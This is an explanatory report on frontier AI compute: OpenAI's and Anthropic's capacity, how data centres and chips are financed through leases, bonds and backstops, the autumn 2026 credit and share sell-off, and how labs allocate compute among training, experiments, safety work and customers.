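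In a message with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI compared its computing capacity with Anthropic's. OpenAI's had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company planned to have 30 by 2030. It estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI argued that a company with too little compute would be unable to serve its customers or improve its products, and that Anthropic's customers were bearing the consequences of its short-sightedness.

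OpenAI was right about demand. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, climbed from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios. Anthropic later acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its compute needs and that demand exceeded the compute it had.

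Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, as Global Data Center Hub reports. Leases that it had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Between May and October, it signed a series of deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI's estimates of Anthropic's capacity predate these deals and may now be too low.

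The earlier caution was less clearly a mistake. Anthropic lost some customers' goodwill and paid more for compute in the third quarter, but it entered 2026 with modest obligations and ended the second quarter with an operating profit. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, perhaps partly because it was short of compute. Mowshowitz instead emphasises model quality, since several of Anthropic's releases were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in the spring that investor demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had shown discipline.

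OpenAI's larger bet is also unfinished. Most of the 30 gigawatts has not been built yet, and OpenAI, which plans to list its shares in 2027, has not published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's. Buying aggressively looks good in any year when demand rises quickly. A stall in demand after the contracts have started would test the strategy, and neither company has been through one.

The two companies now differ less in how much they buy, and Anthropic's remaining caution is mainly in the order in which it signs contracts. Its stated strategy is to secure data centres early and delay the larger spending on accelerators. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, by Tully's figure, so a company that commits only to the building can postpone committing to most of the cost. It can't wait long, because it also has to order the chips more than a year ahead. Some of Anthropic's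 power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases with Broadcom, so it would still be paying for a site after several generations of chips had been replaced.

### Will financing stop the growth of compute?

The pessimistic argument is that compute can keep growing at its recent pace only if spending multiplies every year, and developers do not earn enough to pay for that themselves. On this view, outside investors will not make up the difference, because they cannot tell whether the revenue will come and no one else is willing to carry that risk for them. Growth in compute must then fall to what the developers' own income allows.

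Anthropic's compute bill has been growing fourfold a year, a rate that even optimistic lenders could not finance for long. Two more years at that rate would take the bill from $40 billion a year to about $630 billion, nearly as much as Axios expects all the largest cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026. This growth is measured in dollars, so it already includes any savings from falling compute prices.

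The claim about income is true, but it matters less for a developer that rents its compute, which pays from revenue as it goes and does not need profits large enough to buy a data centre. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. It would need revenue of about $93 billion, 37% above its third-quarter pace, to cover the $70.7 billion due in the year from October and its other operating costs at the third-quarter rate, excluding the donation charges. Its revenue grew by more than 37% in the third quarter alone, although price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Any further short-term compute would add to its costs.

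Renting shifts the problem of raising money up front to the companies that own the chips and buildings. The main dispute is whether they can raise it, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines this through a single case. In November 2025 Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was then below $9 billion, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026 Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time of the announcement. Much of the financing was arranged before Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

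Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Separate companies, not Anthropic, borrowed the money, and Anthropic's promised payments help to repay it. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors provided the remaining $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's protection, but at a higher interest rate.

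Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute, at least in the near term. The case refutes the strongest form of the pessimistic claim, that investors will wait for the revenue before they lend. It also shows that suppliers will carry part of the risk.

The conclusion is less certain for larger sums. The debt that Epoch AI studied is about a twentieth of what Anthropic has now promised to pay. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for several developers through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion, and if Broadcom backed the same 87% of the debt, it would be backing up to $600 billion. Lenders who trust Broadcom to cover $30 billion may not trust it to cover $600 billion. Investors would then have to lend more without its backing, which they have so far done for only 13% of the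 chip debt.

Epoch AI also assumes that AI companies and their market will keep growing, and that the first loans will perform as expected, reassuring later lenders. Neither assumption had been properly tested by August. Lenders were still releasing the chip money in stages as equipment arrived, with about $24 billion expected by the summer of 2027. Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case, because its revenue grew about fivefold within months of the plan. Lenders could not have known that it would, so their willingness to lend still counts as evidence. But a developer with slower growth might not get the same terms, and Anthropic might not either if its growth slowed further.

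The fall in AI shares came after the study and bears on the conclusion only indirectly, because the study concerns lending, while share prices mainly affect how cheaply a company can raise money by selling shares. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the sale price on their first day of trading, even though worries about AI drove the main US indexes to seven-month lows that day. The sale raised more than the previous record, the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors were evidently still willing to put very large sums into a leading AI developer.

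One successful sale doesn't show that smaller developers or data centre builders can still raise money on the terms of early 2026. A fall in customers' spending is the more serious danger, because it would weaken the protections in these deals at the same time. Anthropic would have less revenue to pay its leases, its suppliers would be selling fewer chips just as lenders asked them to honour their promises, and the chips that secure the loans would be worth less.

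Even then, the growth of company fleets would be affected before the next training run. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would cost between 2% and 8% of the compute payments due in the year from October, so Anthropic could do it with capacity already under contract. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Epoch AI's main estimate of the largest run that efficient data movement allows, would cost at least 30% of those payments at the lower price and nearly all of them at the higher price. Without new financing, Anthropic could do a run of that size only by taking chips away from its customers and its other research.

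## Who lends the money and who bears the loss

A developer that can't pay for all the compute it needs has to use other people's money, and whoever provides it takes on part of the risk that demand will fall short. Several companies usually have a stake in a large cluster. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent both to the developer, each with its own lenders. The contracts between them determine who loses money if demand falls short, and so who needs convincing before construction starts.

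### Six sources of money

The simplest source of money is a parent company's cash flow. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* notes that large technology companies paid for most of the early AI boom this way. However, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud and data centre businesses, will spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, and will not recover until 2029.

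A developer can also sell shares, as Anthropic did in November, or join a company with other income, as xAI did when it became part of SpaceX early in 2026. SpaceX has a rocket and satellite business, and it sold shares in June to raise more money. Its investors took on xAI's risks. In October the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default rose sharply, along with Oracle's and Broadcom's, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026).

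Under a long-term cloud contract, the developer promises years of payments and the cloud company finds the money to build. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. A chipmaker may also help a customer pay by lending to it, buying its shares or guaranteeing its debts, and gets some of the money back when the customer orders chips.

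Lenders also accept chips as security. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips. In 2024 it arranged to borrow $7.5 billion against its GPUs and its customers' contracts, at an average interest rate of about 11%.

The last method uses a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project. The vehicle borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to a technology company, whose rent repays the debt. If the project fails, lenders can claim the vehicle's building and income, but they can claim the technology company's assets only as far as the lease or a guarantee allows.

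| Source of money | What repays it | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's cash flow | The parent's other businesses | The parent's shareholders |
| Equity | Future profits | Shareholders, before any lender |
| Long-term cloud contract | The developer's payments | The developer, then the cloud company and its lenders |
| Supplier credit | The customer's revenue or share price | The supplier |
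| Loan secured on chips | Rent for the chips | The borrower, then the lenders if the chips sell for less than the debt |
| Vehicle borrowing against a lease | The tenant's rent | The tenant while it can pay, then the vehicle's owners, then its lenders |

### Why lenders look at the tenant

Lenders want fixed payments for many years, and a model is poor security for such a loan. A model can be behind its competitors on the day it comes out, as Kahn judged GPT-4.5 to be. A lender that seized a model's weights would also need chips, engineers and customers to earn anything from them. By contrast, a lease obliges a company to pay an agreed rent whether or not its models sell.

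The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) reduces data centre financing to the question of who pays the rent and how reliable that income is. According to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a rating of a data centre bond is in substance a rating of the lease. A well-drafted lease can improve the rating, for example by preventing the tenant from leaving early or by making it pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, but the credit of the tenant and any guarantor limits how high the rating can go.

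Clifford Chance compares two sites that one developer financed about six weeks apart. At one, a financially strong technology company rented the space itself. At the other, such a company only guaranteed the rent of a tenant with no credit rating. Investors accepted about 0.2 percentage points less interest where the strong company was the tenant, although timing and construction terms may explain some of the difference.

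When a lender relies on the tenant's rent, the tenant takes on the risk that AI revenue will disappoint, and the lender is safe only if the tenant can pay from other income. Meta could pay rent from advertising, but Oracle would find it much harder to replace OpenAI's payments.

### Hyperion, step by step

Hyperion is a Meta campus under construction in Louisiana, with a planned capacity of about 2 gigawatts. Meta (2025) announced its financing in October of that year, together with the investment firm Blue Owl. The arrangement works as follows:

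1. Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl formed a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%.
2. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.
3. The owners agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their holdings, which makes $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.
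4. A vehicle called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds to Pimco, BlackRock and others, to fund Blue Owl's side. Blue Owl added about $3 billion of equity.
5. Meta manages construction and will rent the entire campus when it is finished, on four-year leases that it can extend.
6. Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation.

The bonds and equity total about $30 billion, well over Blue Owl's share of the building costs. The difference presumably covers interest of about $1.8 billion a year until the rent starts, plus other expenses.

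The guarantee makes the short lease acceptable to lenders. Data centre leases for large technology companies normally last at least ten years, as Bisnow points out, and after four years Meta will still owe nothing for the rest of the building's life. If it leaves, however, it may have to make a payment:

**payment = guaranteed value − market value, up to a cap**

As an invented example, suppose Meta guarantees that the campus will be worth $20 billion after eight years, and it is then worth $12 billion. If Meta does not renew its lease, it pays the $8 billion difference. Quinn Emanuel puts Meta's actual maximum commitment at $28 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders.

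Meta also bears most of the construction risk. If the campus is late, Meta pays full rent and gets credits back gradually, and it covers any costs beyond 105% of the budget, according to a blog post by the investor findvalue23 in *Study*. A collapse in AI demand would therefore hurt Meta first. Lenders would lose money if Meta could not pay, or if the campus lost more value than the capped guarantee covers. They also have some exposure at the end, because the bonds mature in 2049 and the guarantee expires four years earlier if operations start in 2029.

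### Why an A+ bond paid 6.58%

S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, according to The Information. That is well inside "investment grade", the range for borrowers whom agencies consider unlikely to default. Yet the bonds yielded 6.58% a year at issue, which *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (Goldman, 2025) describes as closer to the yield of "junk" bonds, those rated below investment grade. Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44%, according to findvalue23. The 1.14-point gap costs about $310 million a year on the full debt.

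Some of the gap reflects real risk. S&P's analysts thought the project itself was fairly risky but that Meta's backing reduced the risk. The campus was unfinished, and the lenders' protection was a capped, conditional guarantee, which is weaker than a plain promise by Meta to repay.

A yield also has to be high enough to sell the whole offering, and a rating does not measure how high that is. This was the largest private debt offering ever, with an unfamiliar structure and a rating from only one agency. Private lenders often charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks for construction loans, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*.

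The price after the sale suggests that most of the gap came from the need to find buyers for so much debt. Bisnow reports that the bonds soon traded above 110 cents per dollar of face value. A buyer at 110 cents would have earned about 5.8% a year if the vehicle repaid all the principal in 2049, and less if it repaid gradually. That is at most 0.4 percentage points more than Meta's own bonds had yielded.

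Meta accepted the higher cost partly to keep the debt off its balance sheet, but the rating agencies disagree about whether the debt should still count as Meta's. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P does not count Meta's guarantee as debt, because an appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's thinks the accounting does not match the economics and may add such obligations to a company's debt when rating it. Meta's auditor approved the treatment but singled it out as especially hard to judge.

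Moody's counts $969 billion of lease commitments at five large technology companies, more than two thirds of which is not yet on the companies' balance sheets. If rating agencies start to treat these commitments as debt, financing vehicles will add less to technology companies' borrowing capacity than they appear to. Meta has nevertheless repeated the arrangement in El Paso, Texas, where BlackRock's funds own 80% of the project and a vehicle is borrowing $12.5 billion, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*.

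### Oracle's campus in Michigan

Oracle is leasing a campus of about a gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan, to supply OpenAI. In April 2026 the developer, Related Digital, finished raising $16 billion for the campus. Funds of the investment firm Blackstone provided about $2 billion in equity. The other $14 billion came from bonds that pay fixed annual interest of 7.5% of their face value.

The bonds run for 19.5 years. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* reports that the vehicle pays only interest for six years and then repays the principal over 13. In those first six years, it pays $1.05 billion a year. If the later payments are equal, they come to about $1.7 billion a year, and total interest exceeds the amount borrowed.

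The bonds depend on Oracle's credit, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026), although The Next Web writes that investors are relying on the facility's cash flow and not on Oracle's creditworthiness. Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases, the rent starts on a fixed date even if the buildings are late, and a decline in the tenant's credit could lower the bonds' BBB rating. KBRA expects the vehicle's income to average 1.14 times its debt payments. A 12% fall in rent would use up that margin, so the bonds are sound only if Oracle pays almost everything it owes.

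| | Hyperion | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Meta | Oracle, for OpenAI's use |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion | $14 billion |
| Rating | A+ | BBB |
| Coupon | 6.58% | 7.5% |
| Maturity | 2049 | 2045 |
| Protection if the tenant leaves | Capped guarantee of value | Repayment does not depend on renewal |
| Price in mid-October 2026 | About 92 cents | 87 cents |

Michigan has a stronger lease than Hyperion but a weaker tenant in Oracle, whose credit rating, IFR noted in early 2026, was only two notches above junk. If OpenAI, which has never made an annual profit, stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent, and its shareholders would take the first loss. The bondholders would lose money only if Oracle then failed to pay its rent and a new tenant offered less.

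Pimco, the large bond investor that also bought into Hyperion, took about $10 billion of the Michigan bonds, or about 70% of the debt. *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*, by Bloomberg's Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong, attributes the $10 billion figure to people with knowledge of the sale. Pimco declined to comment to Reuters (2026), but Pimco's law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026), has since confirmed that Pimco's funds were the biggest buyer, without giving an amount. The sale followed months of negotiations that repeatedly stopped and started.

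Banks normally make a large loan and then sell pieces of it to other investors, but this stopped working for Oracle's projects, which gave banks a reason to hold back. JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of $38 billion in loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, and several banks were reaching their internal limits on exposure to a single risk, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which cites the Financial Times. EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that many potential buyers could take no more debt tied to Oracle.

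Doubts about AI played some part too. The Next Web cites analysts at TD Cowen who thought banks were worried that demand would not last, and Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported in January that some investors had balked at the project's risks. The reason for Blue Owl's absence is disputed. The American Bazaar cites a Financial Times report that Blue Owl withdrew over unfavourable debt terms, while Oracle said that Related Digital had chosen another partner.

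The concentration limits are better documented, and they explain why a bond sale succeeded where bank lending had stalled. Bank of America and three other banks still placed the bonds, according to their lawyers, Paul Hastings (2026). The banks could earn fees for this without keeping the debt.

### Buildings, chips and models age differently

Long-term debt is easiest to justify for a data centre building, which can last for decades, and hardest for a model, which may lead its competitors for only a few months. AI chips fall in between. Cleary Gottlieb gives their average life as about seven years and says some people expect as little as three.

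The main deals mostly follow this order:

| Financing | Assets it covers | Length of the debt or lease |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion bonds | Buildings, power, cooling and network connections | Bonds to 2049, first leases for 4 years |
| Michigan bonds | Construction of the campus | 19.5 years |
| Anthropic's data centre loans | Data centres at five sites | Some power and site contracts run for 20 years |
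| Anthropic's chip financing | Google TPUs | 5-year leases |
| CoreWeave's 2024 loan | GPUs and customer contracts | Repayments from January 2026 |

Neither Hyperion's announcement nor KBRA's description of Michigan includes AI chips, and the costs are consistent with chips being left out. Hyperion's $27 billion is about $13 million per megawatt, and Michigan's $16 billion is about $16 million. Cleary Gottlieb gives $8–14 million per megawatt for a building alone and $21–31 million with chips and servers. Somebody must pay for the chips separately, and again each time they are replaced. Over 19.5 years, Michigan would need nearly three generations of chips if each lasted seven years, or more than six if each lasted three.

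Hyperion's four-year lease suits the lifespan of the chips better than that of the building. Meta can reconsider the lease when its first chips are ageing, but the building will have decades of use left, which Meta's guarantee covers. IFR attributes the shorter leases partly to fears that chips will quickly become obsolete.

The same uncertainty is more dangerous for a loan secured directly on chips. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to buy them and repays $2 billion of principal a year. If the chips lose value evenly, the lender's position depends on how long they last:

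| After | Debt remaining | Value if chips last 7 years | Value if chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $8 billion | $8.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2 years | $6 billion | $7.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 3 years | $4 billion | $5.7 billion | Nothing |

The lender could always recover its money by selling the chips if they had a seven-year life, but with a three-year life it never could and would depend on the customers' contracts. Older chips kept their value during the 2026 shortage, but in a slump the lender could lose the protection of both resale value and contracts at once.

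No loan in these deals is secured mainly by a model. If a developer spends borrowed money on a training run, the lender depends on the company's other income, because the model may be outdated before the first repayment is due.

### Backstops and circular financing

A backstop lets a weak tenant borrow on a stronger company's credit. In October 2025 TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% to build a data centre in New York State for Fluidstack, a neocloud. Google promised to pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack defaulted. In exchange, Google received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf. Investors placed orders for about $10 billion of the bonds. Quinn Emanuel counts more than $5 billion of such promises by Google through Fluidstack.

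These promises can leave lenders exposed during construction. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a construction delay can let the tenant cancel its lease, in which case the backstop may never take effect. Clifford Chance finds that bonds get junk ratings when the stronger company's support starts only when rent payments begin, because bondholders bear the construction risk. TeraWulf's bonds were rated junk despite Google's involvement.

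NVIDIA supports its customers in other ways. It owns about 7% of CoreWeave and agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, according to Quinn Emanuel. It also rents a data centre in Texas from the developer Hut 8, whose lenders can therefore rely on NVIDIA's credit.

Critics call this circular financing, because the money NVIDIA invests can come back as orders for its chips. They compare it with the late 1990s, when the telecoms suppliers Nortel and Lucent lent to their own customers. The loans made sales look strong, but Nortel's became worthless when its customers defaulted. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has also warned that many financing and business relationships in AI are self-referential, as 赵 reports in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*.

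For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's own chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of the developer's shares, but has $3 billion less cash. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses only the $3 billion it spent making the chips. The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more if they had valued the company as though those sales would continue.

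Defenders of circular deals reply that the demand is real. The Next Web reports Oracle's argument that customers have already committed by contract. That argument is weak when the customer is OpenAI, which needs investors' money to meet its commitments. Revenue from customers outside these deals is better evidence. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its compute costs, so it was not relying on its suppliers to pay for the compute it used then. Circular deals can still exaggerate how fast demand is growing, and they leave a supplier exposed to the same customers through sales, shareholdings and guarantees.

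### The market fall of autumn 2026

Lenders became more demanding before AI shares fell. In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found that investors wanted better terms from AI companies but not from most other borrowers. They were worried about how much debt was coming, not that hyperscalers would default. As part of that supply, Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion in 2027.

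Riskier borrowers had more trouble raising money. All four junk-rated data centre bond sales since July were at a discount, compared with three of ten in the preceding year, according to 董 in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to sell its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with a 7.875% coupon and promise to repay some of the principal early. Three large banks that had helped finance Oracle's projects had also become more cautious.

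Shares then fell in October, after OpenAI postponed its share sale and Anthropic's growth slowed. NVIDIA lost about $270 billion of market value in a week, and CoreWeave's share price fell about 17%, 赵 reports. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Xinhua reported another drop on 4 December, which left the Nasdaq slightly lower than on 5 November.

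Bonds fell too, even those for sites with strong tenants. Hyperion's bonds traded above face value in early July but had fallen to about 92 cents on the dollar by mid-October. Bonds for a Georgia site that Microsoft rents fell below 88 cents. CoreWeave's dropped below 80 cents and yielded nearly 15%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as an early warning for AI investment generally. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave did not need NVIDIA's money and that its cost of capital was falling, but bond prices that week suggested the cost was rising.

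Michigan's vehicle still pays 7.5% on the bonds it has already sold, even though their price has fallen to 87 cents on the dollar. Investors who sell at that price bear the loss. But a buyer at that price earns a little over 9% a year, so a similar new project would have to offer about as much. On $14 billion, an extra 1.5 percentage points of interest would cost $210 million a year.

Large borrowers could still raise money. 金融界 reports that technology giants borrowed tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October, although some AI infrastructure debt yielded more than 10% and banks found it harder to pass risks to insurers. US data centre builders and neoclouds had by then sold $37 billion of junk bonds in 2026, more than four times the 2025 total, according to *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which MATR reprinted from Forbes.

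There is less evidence of changes to planned sites. 董 reported in early October that no major deal had been withdrawn. An Oracle site in New Mexico with $18 billion of loans was in trouble, but mainly because its electricity supply was late. Oracle invoked a clause covering events beyond its control. People familiar with the loan said Oracle would owe rent even if the power never arrived, which would protect the lenders as long as Oracle could pay.

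By November some neoclouds had shelved bond sales and banks were tightening terms even for projects with hyperscaler guarantees, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). The article is an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, so it is weaker evidence than the bond prices, but it fits the autumn's pattern of the smallest and weakest builders losing access to money first. The largest training runs mostly use sites with stronger tenants.

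Higher interest rates alone would not stop those sites. About 70% of the debt behind Anthropic's infrastructure plan is for chips and the rest is for data centres. If the interest rate rose from 7.5% to 10.5%, equal yearly payments would rise by 8% on five-year chip debt and 24% on 20-year data-centre debt, or about 10% overall. Banks' limits on their exposure to a single company, which they reached with Oracle, are a more serious obstacle, because a bank at its limit will not lend that company more at any interest rate.

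## Dividing a company's compute among its teams

Once a developer has financed its chips, it must decide how to use them. It can use them for the final training run of its next model, for experiments that test ideas on smaller models, or to generate training data with existing models. It can also use them for safety work, such as studying how a model behaves when nobody is checking, or to serve customers.

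A project's compute cost is better measured by opportunity cost than by the rent on the chips, which the company pays whichever project it chooses. Opportunity cost is the value of the company's best alternative use of the same chips.

### What a month of a cluster could buy instead

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at Meta's training speed. In 30 days without stoppages it delivers about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is one month of a final run. The same compute would also pay for all of the following:

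| Experiments | What each could train | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 billion parameters on 9.7 trillion tokens | 10% |
| 400 | 5 billion parameters on 3.9 trillion tokens | 40% |
| 5,000 | 1 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens | 50% |

Suppose the company has the cluster for four months before its next model is due. It can train for all four, or experiment for one month and train for three. The experiments improve that model only if they make training more than 33% more efficient. With eight months available, the gain needs to exceed only about 14%, because it applies to seven months of training instead of three.

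Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the whole field takes about three months to achieve a 33% gain and about six weeks to achieve a 14% gain. One month of experiments at one company would have to be very productive to achieve a 33% gain. But unlike an extra month of training, a good idea also helps every later model. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the fourth month of training lowers this model's loss by about 1.4%.

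Serving customers also needs compute from the cluster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $16 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in nearly $7. A month of the cluster costs about $125 million at the lower of the two prices used for Anthropic's runs, and at the same ratio it would bring in over $800 million. That ratio is an average, and extra capacity earns that much only when customers are waiting for it, as Anthropic's were.

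The table also assumes that researchers can design and interpret 5,410 experiments in a month, or about 11 each for a staff of 500. If they can't, some of the chips are more useful in a final training run, which requires far fewer decisions per FLOP.

### Who decides

In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company divides its compute at three levels. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of applications, Fidji Simo, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects. A small operations team reassigns the GPUs, often from projects that are winding down to new ones.

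The levels separate choices that need different knowledge. Deciding whether an experiment deserves 500 GPUs is a scientific judgement, but no scientific result can settle how many paying users the company should turn away to run it. The arrangement works less well for very large runs, because an operations team can collect a few hundred GPUs from finished projects, but a run that needs most of a site requires someone senior enough to stop many projects at once.

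Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described frequent meetings about how to allocate the company's compute. These make sense when demand changes faster than supply. New chips take more than a year to arrive, so in the meantime a company can give one team more compute only by giving another less or by renting at short notice. As far as these accounts show, neither company lets teams bid against each other, though Google Brain once gave its researchers internal credits to spend on compute.

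### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses a small part of its compute for final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development, and that the final runs of released models made up only a minority of that $5 billion. OpenAI's fleet has grown much larger since then.

According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share was about 71%.

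In September, Anthropic published a finer breakdown of its research compute for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% and AI-led research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Press accounts differ on the second figure, which EconoTimes treats as a share of all the company's research and development compute.

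If July resembled the first half of the year, Anthropic was spending about $250 million a week on compute for purposes other than serving customers, and 6% of that is $15 million. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor measure of effort. For example, fifty people studying a model's internal calculations might use fewer chips than one person testing a new training recipe.

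A single week is also not enough to establish the usual split, which may change when a large run starts or ends. The two figures don't show how Anthropic divided the rest of its research compute among final runs, experiments and data generation. They are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much compute went to customers.

Anthropic also measured AI's role in its research by counting tasks. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work. Separate Claude evaluators graded how automated it was, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

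The 26% and 12% figures can both be right because tasks differ greatly in how much compute they use. Writing an analysis script and running a thousand-GPU experiment each count as a task, but the experiment uses nearly all the compute. A company could therefore hand much of its research to AI before the change appeared in its compute figures. The task measure also has a weakness, because Claude was grading itself.

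Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute allocation because compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify. Nobody outside the company has verified these numbers yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor such figures with about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

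### OpenAI's promise of 20%

It is hard to hold a company to a promise that a team will get a set percentage of its compute. In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

The wording allows very different amounts, because OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the 2023 fleet of about 100,000 H100-equivalents stands in roughly for what OpenAI had secured by the time of the promise, three readings give:

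| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents, end of 2023 | End of 2025 | Share of fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever the company has at the time | 20,000 | 340,000 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, kept for four years | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| A fifth of one year's output of the 2023 fleet, spread over four years | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |

Many people understood OpenAI's promise as the top row does, but the words "to date" suggest a narrower reading. "Secured" could also include chips under contract but not yet delivered, which would raise the figures in the lower two rows. Under either of those rows, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still been using only about 1% of its fleet or less on the problem by the end of 2025.

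Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

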